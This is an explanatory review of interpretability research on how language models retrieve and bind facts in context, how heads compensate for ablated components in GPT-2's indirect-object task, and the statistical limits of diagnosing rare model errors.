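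At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads instead raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain was possible without targeting retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62, but it did slightly better, at 45.86, when the heads masked in the copy were chosen at random from the whole model.

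In Llama, training raised the retrieval scores of the masked heads by an average of 0.051, while those of the other heads hardly changed. But most of the benefit came on tasks that involve more than finding a fact. Scores rose from 3.09 to 5.25 for writing answers with citations and from 13.73 to 18.16 for ranking passages by relevance.

Synthetic recall is the part of HELMET closest to the needle test, and the one on which Llama already made few errors. RetMask raised Llama's score only from 95.13 to 95.44. The control, which trained Llama against a copy without some of its other heads, raised it to 96.69. The control also scored higher than RetMask when Ma and Okazaki repeated the experiment with a different set of instructions. This suggests that weak retrieval heads did not cause most of the remaining recall errors, because strengthening them should then have removed more errors than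 the control did.

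## Retrieving one of many paired items

A head that matches tokens can find "pie" in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", but the answer is "Ann". The model has to store which name goes with which food, then use one to find the other. Researchers call this binding. Early experiments suggested that models retrieve the answer by its pair's position in the list. Later experiments on longer lists found two more mechanisms, so a wrong answer can have more than one cause.

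### Tags for the first and second pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model a prompt in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors of both members of a pair, and answers by retrieving the country whose tag matches the tag on the name.

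To test this, they estimated the average difference between the two tags and used it to swap the tags on the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the tags on the names, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

When Feng and Steinhardt moved the positional encodings of the two names past each other, the answers barely changed, so the tags aren't simply token positions. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace of the model's activations that mainly encodes an item's place in the list. Changing the activations within that subspace changed which items the model paired.

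### The lookback account

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model could use these order tags. In one story, a character fills a container with beer, and then another character fills a second container with coffee. When asked about the second character's drink, Llama 3 70B first retrieves the tag "second" at the last token, then matches it to the same tag at "coffee" and copies the word.

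They call this a lookback. The tag at the last token is the pointer, which forms the query. The tag at "coffee" is the address, which forms the key. The word itself is the payload, which the OV circuit brings back.

The researchers tested the account by combining interchange interventions (activation patching) with a causal model, a short program that describes what they think the network computes. They replaced a variable in the program and the corresponding activation in the network with values from a second input, then checked whether the program and the network gave the same answer.

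The second story reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so the answer was the first drink, tea. Patching the last token from this story into the original at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original but the right answer to neither story, so the patch must have carried "first" rather than the name of a drink. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" because the model had already retrieved the word.

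This is strong evidence for order tags, but only in very short lists. Each story had two characters and two drinks, and Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly.

### Why position and matching words aren't enough

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups of two or three items. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism finds the group by its place in the list.
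- The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to the answer.

The lexical mechanism may seem the obvious way to answer "Who loves pie?", but the causal mask prevents it. To copy "Ann", a head has to attend to the position of "Ann" and find something there that matches "pie". The model computed that position's vectors before it reached "pie", so they can't contain the word. The reflexive mechanism gets around this in three steps:

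1. At "pie" in the list, the model looks back at "Ann" and stores a pointer to it.
2. At "pie" in the question, the model looks up the earlier "pie" and retrieves the pointer.
3. At the last token, the model uses the pointer to find "Ann" and copies the name.

The model can answer "What does Ann love?" without this indirect method. The answer comes after the name, so the position of "pie" can hold a record of "Ann" for the lexical mechanism to match.

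Experiments that block attention support this difference. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% after Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the question word's attention to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy stayed at 90% even after they blocked the question word's attention to all the listed items in every layer.

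### One patch, three predictions

In ordinary prompts, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts like this one:

| Place in list | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
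| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual into the original. Without the patch, the model answers "tea". With it, each mechanism predicts something else:

- **Positional: jam.** The counterfactual asks about the second pair, and the second pair in the original is Joe and jam.
- **Lexical: ale.** The counterfactual asks about Ann, who loves ale in the original.
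- **Reflexive: pie.** The pointer leads to "pie", which the original also contains.

The third prediction is ambiguous because "pie" is also the counterfactual's answer, so the patch could have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactuals whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the original. The model didn't answer "cod" until they patched one layer later. At the earlier layer, the patch must have held something that the model still had to look up in the list. This could be the word's identity in a form that attention can match but the output layer can't yet read, so "pointer" describes the signal's function more accurately than its content.

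### A signal that blurs in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks but tested only two of the models on all ten. In gemma-2-2b-it, the binding information accumulated at the last token in layers 16 to 18.

With 20 groups, this model followed the positional mechanism almost exclusively at the start and end of the list. In the middle, that mechanism explained only about 20% of its answers. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction, and most of the rest came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted. The positional signal therefore remained but was too imprecise to identify a single group. Padding shorter lists to the length of the 20-group lists left the pattern mostly unchanged, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

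*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. At the question, the model forms an address that gives a fact's position in the order stated, and the addresses for facts in the middle of a list lie close together. The model's design also affects the signal. Enouen and Galhotra compared positional encodings and found that order tags were hardest to read in a design that confines positional encoding to part of the model, though the words needed for lexical retrieval remained easy to read.

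Very long inputs weaken the signals further. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism lost influence. They suggest this could explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text.

### What 95% agreement means

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one causal model, which gives group i the score

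Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the model to the network's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive weights can differ from group to group. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

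The researchers compared these probabilities, q, with the network's own, p, using the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) − ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i / m_i), where m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2

The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. On combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R not used for fitting, the full model averaged 0.95. Putting all the probability on the positional group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

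The comparison with 0.44 overstates the importance of the other two mechanisms, because the version that scored 0.44 also assumes a perfectly sharp positional signal. A version with only a blurred positional signal scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its group, so much of the improvement comes from allowing for the blur.

The similarity score compares probabilities, so a similarity of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the causal model predicts 95% of answers. If the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the causal model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the similarity is about 0.95, even though the causal model overestimates the chance of the second answer threefold. That is accurate enough to describe typical behaviour, but not to predict rare errors. The researchers also averaged the network's probabilities over 150 patched runs for each combination,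 which hides differences between prompts.

### Two routes to the same kind of mistake

The mixture suggests how a model could usually be right even though one of its signals is poor. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently chose the group that both signals indicated.

Suppose the answer is in group 10, and use invented numbers for the signals. The positional signal adds 3 to the score of group 10 and 2.5 to the score of each neighbouring group. The lexical signal adds 4 to the score of whichever group it points to. The table omits the reflexive signal and shows only groups 9, 10, 11 and 15.

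| Lexical signal | Group 10 (right) | Groups 9 and 11 together | Group 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to group 10 | 98% | 2% | below 1% |
| Missing | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Points to group 15 | 20% | 25% | 55% |

In the second row, the error comes from one diffuse signal without a sharper one to correct it. In the third row, two usually reliable signals disagree, and the wrong one is stronger. This could happen if Ann plays rock on the piano and pop on the guitar. A question about what Ann plays on the guitar has only one right answer, but "Ann" matches both groups. The experiments in *Mixing Mechanisms* didn't include such cases, because no item occurred twice in a list.

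Either correcting the lexical signal or making the positional signal stronger and sharper would fix the answer in both failing rows, so a successful repair doesn't show which signal was at fault. Real signals also affect one another in ways the formula leaves out. For example, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed to a group near the positional signal's group, and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive signal's group.

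### Errors that nobody induced

Patching creates conflicts on purpose, so it can't show how often conflicts cause ordinary mistakes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, studied errors that seven models made without any intervention. They used AUROC to measure how well an item's place in the list predicted errors. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.593 to 0.843.

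However, the wrong items the models named were no more likely than chance to be neighbours of the correct one, although a blurred positional signal should favour neighbours. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested position alone, not the full mixture of mechanisms. They also put 256 unrelated tokens between the list and the question, and their models did best on early items rather than on items at both ends of the list. The result is a reason to doubt that blur alone explains natural errors, but it doesn't refute the three-mechanism account.

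A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model failed to store the pair or failed to retrieve it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers) to identify the right answer from a model's internal vectors at the last token. Each prompt had eight pairs. When the models answered incorrectly, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed answers.

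A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, though. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that the tokens describing one character in a list also carry the previous character's traits. The model used this second copy to compare neighbouring characters, but not to answer direct questions such as which character was tall.

Interventions give stronger evidence that, in some failures, the model still holds enough of the right information to recover the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the residual stream towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This raised average accuracy across eight models by 16.8 percentage points, and one small model improved from 32% to 75%. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that amplifying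 order signals corrects binding failures in models that process images.

The gains were much smaller for models that were already accurate. The two that had scored about 89% improved by only 2.0 and 0.7 points. In the probe experiment, Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of questions correctly, which left about four errors in each test of 200 questions, too few for the researchers to estimate how often the right answer was still readable.

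### When the pairs change

A text can also update a fact that the model has already read. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models prompts in which box R holds a rabbit and box S a sock, and then the two boxes swap contents. The models redirected the lookup when they reached the question, and didn't appear to rewrite the stored pairs at the swap. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of such questions.

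In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a less reliable shortcut for removals. When a text says to remove an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed, regardless of which box the text names. This always works on the standard test, where each object is in only one box and every removal names the correct box.

The finding predicted a new kind of error. If the hat is in box 3 and the text says to remove it from box 0, the hat should stay in box 3. CodeLlama 13B wrongly left out the object in 84% of such cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. Erasing the removal mark at the best layer brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's, which is good evidence that the mark caused many of them. The model is applying a rule that happens to work on the standard test, so these errors can be explained without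 a blurred position or a weak match.

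## Redundant heads and the limits of ablation

When a head is removed, other components may make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Removal can therefore be a misleading test of whether an answer depends on a head, even though it seems the most direct one. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The example prompt names Mary once and John twice, and the right answer is "Mary".

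### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task, but it may have scored answers differently.) They traced most of the work to 26 heads, which find the name in three steps:

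1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Some induction heads do the same job.
2. S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") carry this signal to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads at the last position therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy it.

The three name movers are L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9), L9H9 and L10H0. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads in the last layers supplied the name instead. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers".

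Only four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two favoured "John". So a head's behaviour in the intact model doesn't reliably show whether it can serve as a backup.

Redundancy also makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete, because a circuit can reproduce a model's normal answers without including every head that can take over when others are removed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average, the circuit still produced 87% of the full logit difference. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

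### A head that opposes copying

Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which is usually the right one. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) showed that L10H7 also lowers the logits of tokens it attends to in ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

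Both circuits of the head can be checked using its weights. In the OV circuit, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token lowers its own logit enough to place it among the ten that fall most. In the QK circuit, when the query is the direction that raises a token's logit, the best-matching key is that same token's for 95.7% of tokens. The head therefore attends to earlier instances of whatever token the model is about to predict.

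McDougall and colleagues then restricted the head to lowering the logits of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities, but only 45% of its effect when they measured the absolute change in loss on each token. Similar filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so the test is fairly lenient.

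A head that often lowers the right answer can still improve a model, because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the copied one is right 80% of the time, but earlier heads give it a probability of 95%. The average loss is

−0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.64

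Lowering the copied token's logit by 1.56 reduces its probability to 80% and the average loss to 0.50. Suppression makes the prediction worse in four cases out of five, but the gain in the fifth outweighs the losses in the other four. Similarly, L10H7 reduces average loss while harming almost as many predictions as it helps. It also makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

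Copy suppression causes self-repair because a negative head has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference rose. The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total rise. The same ablation makes backup heads attend more to the name, because the name movers no longer reduce that attention.

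Wang and colleagues suggested that backups form because of dropout during training. Dropout can't explain all self-repair, since copy suppression also occurs in models trained without it. Copy suppression was weaker in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which also seemed to solve the IOI task differently.

### How three logits become one

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, credit Rushing and Nanda's 2024 study with identifying two more sources of self-repair. One is the normalization just before the logits. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, normalization magnifies whatever is left. The other is a sparse set of MLP neurons that erase part of what an earlier head wrote, and erase less when that head writes nothing.

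The following invented example combines these sources. Its numbers are direct contributions to the logit difference, and for simplicity only the last component includes the effect of normalization.

| Component | Intact | Head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Backup heads | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Negative head | −1.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Erasing neurons | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
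| Everything else, rescaled | +3.0 | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

The head contributes 3 logits in the intact model, but removing it lowers the output by only 1 because changes in other components make up the remaining 2. Of those 2 logits, only 0.8 comes from heads that take over its function, while 0.9 comes from components that stop counteracting it.

### Finding backups with conditional co-ablation

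A backup head may have no measurable effect until the head it replaces is removed. Suppose a model's output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the main head is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is the backup's activation. When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. When q = 0, the output is b. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to prove that measurements of individual components in an intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component.

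Their method, CoAx, therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers:

growth = E(effect without the name movers) − E(effect in the intact model)

E measures the size of a change in the logits:

E(v) = Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²

Here v_i is the change in token i's logit, p_i is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A change that shifts every logit equally has a size of zero, because it doesn't affect the probabilities.

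On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, a known backup had a higher growth score than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best standard method that Gong and colleagues tested on the intact model. However, only four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94.1% figure fell to about 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not only to how much damage their removal does.

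Ablating heads together showed how much they cover for one another. The intact logit difference on these prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even with all 11 heads gone, the model still got 71.4% of the prompts right.

To test whether the backups account for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they froze CoAx's own top eight heads and by 0.27 when they froze random heads, though the figure for random heads varied widely between samples.

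Blocking the backups therefore removes only part of the repair. The name movers had contributed about 2.52 directly, and removing them caused a drop of only 0.28, so the rest of the model made up for roughly 2.24. The known backups' 0.57 is about a quarter of that. Their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the ablation, but the other 133 heads, which include the two negative heads, together changed by slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39.

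A large loss from freezing heads also doesn't show that they are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a variant of attribution patching caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeated random sequences. Removing the main induction heads and ten heads chosen by CoAx always did more damage than removing the main induction heads and ten random heads. But the attribution method, which used only the intact model, did slightly better than CoAx on average.

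### Repair as the release of a standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They varied the strength of the signal instead.

Each test uses two prompts with opposite answers. If an important neuron has the value a on one prompt and a′ on the other, they set it to

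a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The dose λ is +1 for the original value, −1 for the value from the other prompt and 0 for the midpoint, where the neuron no longer favours either answer. Setting a neuron to zero may not be neutral on this scale. If the original value a is 6 and the other prompt's value a′ is 2, the midpoint is 4 and zero corresponds to λ = −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer.

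At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the original answer, and fitted a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the signal on.

The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, but a curve did better, so the response is only approximately linear. The share of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers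 chose components whose weights connected them to words about truth and falsehood.

On the IOI task, researchers varied the signal in the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and measured how the ten circuit heads in later layers responded. The responses of seven heads fitted a line, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, while the backup heads that fitted had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. This agrees with the earlier finding that L10H7 suppresses whatever the name movers predict.

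### Where the two accounts conflict

The two studies agree more than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of 25%. With each step, the average effect of ablating a known backup rose, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. If backups switched on only after a failure, this effect would have stayed flat at first, so the nearly equal increases support the proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

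They disagree about how much the backups matter. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight known backups produced almost half of the total rise in the heads' direct contributions. In the dose experiment, L10H7 dominated, and the slopes of the heads labelled as backups made up only about a quarter of the total. L10H6 shows the difference most clearly. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21, while Ahmad and colleagues found a slope too close to zero to count. (All ten heads passed when they used a different reference for the measurements.)

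The difference between the interventions may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, whereas Ahmad and colleagues interpolated them between their values on two prompts with the names swapped. At the midpoint, the output may still indicate that the model is copying some name. A backup head that responds when no name is being copied could react to zeroing but not to interpolation. Neither study tests this directly.

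The word "opposition" also covers two different cases. Suppose removing the signal moves the dose from +1 to 0, and one head's contribution rises from −0.8 to 0 while another's rises from +0.1 to +0.9. Both heads have a slope of −0.8, so both are counterweights, but only the first worked against the right answer in the intact model. The second did almost nothing until the signal was removed, so most people would call it a backup. The dose account is convincing for L10H7, but a negative slope alone doesn't show that the smaller backup heads worked against the right answer in the intact model.

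### Ablation and a particular error

A head can cause an error even if ablating it has little effect. Suppose a faulty signal from the S-inhibition heads makes the name movers copy "John", and the backups rely on the same signal. Removing the name movers leaves the answer wrong because the backups copy "John" too, even though the name movers produced the error in the intact model. Redundancy of this kind was also one reason Liu and colleagues found errors in flip-flop models hard to trace.

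A head with a large effect on typical prompts isn't necessarily the source of an error either. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The name movers have the largest direct effects on ordinary prompts, but these errors may well start earlier, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The name movers could be copying correctly from wherever the S-inhibition heads' output directs their attention.

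Ablating a head on the failing prompt is more informative, but the result is still ambiguous. Suppose the right name leads by 0.5 logits before L10H7 lowers its logit by 0.9, so the wrong name wins by 0.4. Removing L10H7 corrects the answer. But the head may have suppressed the name exactly as it does on thousands of prompts that the model gets right, and the signal from the name movers may have been unusually weak.

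## Why a handful of failures does not reveal a cause

When the result of an ablation on one failing prompt has several possible explanations, the natural next step is to repeat the ablation on other failures. But a model that is almost always right produces very few failures, and even those may not share a cause.

### What a small count can establish

Suppose a flip-flop model gets 1 read in 100,000 wrong. The sparse test set that Liu and colleagues used contains 353,875 reads, so we expect about 3.5 failures. If errors are independent, about 3% of such tests will show no failures, and about 15% will show six or more.

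Three observed failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true error rate from about 1.7 to 25 in a million. Such small counts also make it hard to compare models. If two equally good models made seven errors between them, the split would be five to two or more uneven 45% of the time, so a five-to-two split is weak evidence that one model is better.

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the error rate p. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean test would have a 5% chance:

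(1 − p)^353,875 = 0.05, so p ≈ 8.5 in a million

A model at that limit would still fail almost 1% of tasks that need 1,000 correct lookups.

The limit also assumes that every read is an independent trial. But the sparse set packs its reads into 100,000 strings, and reads in the same string often depend on the same write. If all the reads in a string succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 100,000 trials, and the limit would rise to about 30 in a million. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) combines 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others to make a million pairs, which are not independent either. To be cautious, it suggests treating them as 1,000 independent samples.

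### Evidence averaged over successes

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on average. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on 999 prompts and −0.5 on one, which it gets wrong. A proposed circuit matches the model exactly on the 999 but has a logit difference of +1 on the last, so it gets that prompt right. The circuit's average logit difference is 100.04% of the model's, and the two agree on 99.9% of prompts, even though the circuit does not explain the model's only error.

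Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked for this problem in real circuits by measuring agreement separately on the model's right and wrong answers. The table shows their results for the "Mary and John" task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages. The manual circuit is the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, and algorithms found the other three.

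| Circuit | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would reproduce about half the model's errors. The circuits reproduce fewer because they tend to give the right answer even when the model doesn't. Yet the manual circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 by the usual measure, which is based on average logit difference.

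The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues searched for a circuit for multiple-choice science questions in Gemma 2 2B, the model was wrong on 38% of the examples they used. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. But on a task about Python function arguments, one circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%).

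Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised its circuit's agreement with GPT-2 small on IOI errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so the new circuit would lose about 30 matches on right answers for every match it gained on errors.

Adding heads that the manual circuit had left out worked much better. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 169 of these errors (75.1%), up from 32 (14.2%). Its agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell by 0.41 percentage points, or about 106 prompts. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did biasing the output towards the wrong name.

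This is good evidence that the missing heads contribute to many of the errors, but obtaining it required hundreds of errors. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, finding 225 errors would take about 22.5 million prompts.

Another approach is to look for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the model. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities. For the IOI circuit, it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their test was harsher than the original because the replacement activations could come from prompts with a different object and place. A circuit for completing a range of years was much more robust, and its top answer matched the model's even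 in its ten worst cases.

They also calculated that such a test needs about 31,000 independent samples to put an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile of divergence with 99.9% confidence. But that bound does not cover the worst 1 in 1,000 inputs, which is 100 times as many inputs as a model with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 gets wrong.

The average score depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on what the researchers removed and what they put in its place. The order of the arithmetic also mattered. For example, the model's logit differences on two prompts might be 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the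 model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Prompts that the model almost gets wrong have little influence on the first figure but can dominate the second. On some individual IOI prompts, the circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent, as we would expect when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

Some researchers want to replace sampled tests with proofs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify that a circuit stays close to the model at every point in a continuous region around each input. They found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits discovered by sampling. So far they have certified circuits only in vision models, and a guarantee about slightly altered pixels doesn't carry over directly to text, where changing one word is a large jump. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees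 which components a search would still select after limited changes to its examples. A component could still be selected after those changes and have nothing to do with the model's errors.

### Testing many heads on few failures

The standard flip-flop model has 48 heads. Suppose a researcher compares each head's behaviour on five failures with its behaviour on five matched successes, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if no head is involved in the errors, the test will flag 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 heads on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 91%. Larger searches produce more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 combinations of head and position, and a 5% test would flag about 179 of those by chance. They avoided this problem by checking their final circuit on new prompts.

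A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 48 heads needs a p-value below about 0.001. Five failures may be too few to reach that. In a sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, five differences in the same direction give p = 2/2⁵ ≈ 0.06. At least 11 failures, all in the same direction, would be needed to pass the corrected threshold.

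*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which, under a standard analysis, a dead salmon's brain appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper recreates the effect in a language model with random weights. Some of the model's internal activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that result. A search for the heads behind a set of failures could be checked in a similar way, by running the whole search on five randomly chosen successes and counting the heads it flags.

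The same problem affects searches for what the failures have in common. Suppose a researcher lists 20 yes-or-no properties of a flip-flop string, such as whether the stored bit is 1, each true of half of all strings. Three unrelated failures will all have the same value for a given property a quarter of the time, so about five of the 20 properties will seem to link them.

Effects also vary from one input to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With five inputs, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√5, or about 22% of the mean effect. A fast approximation often had a standard deviation larger than the mean, which raises the standard error to more than about 45%. A head that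 worked 20% less well on failures would be very hard to detect from five inputs.

These differences can change which circuit the search finds. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their data and repeated the search, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. At that similarity, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. If a researcher derived one circuit from failures and another from successes, a difference of this size would not show that the failures had a different cause, because resampling alone can produce it.

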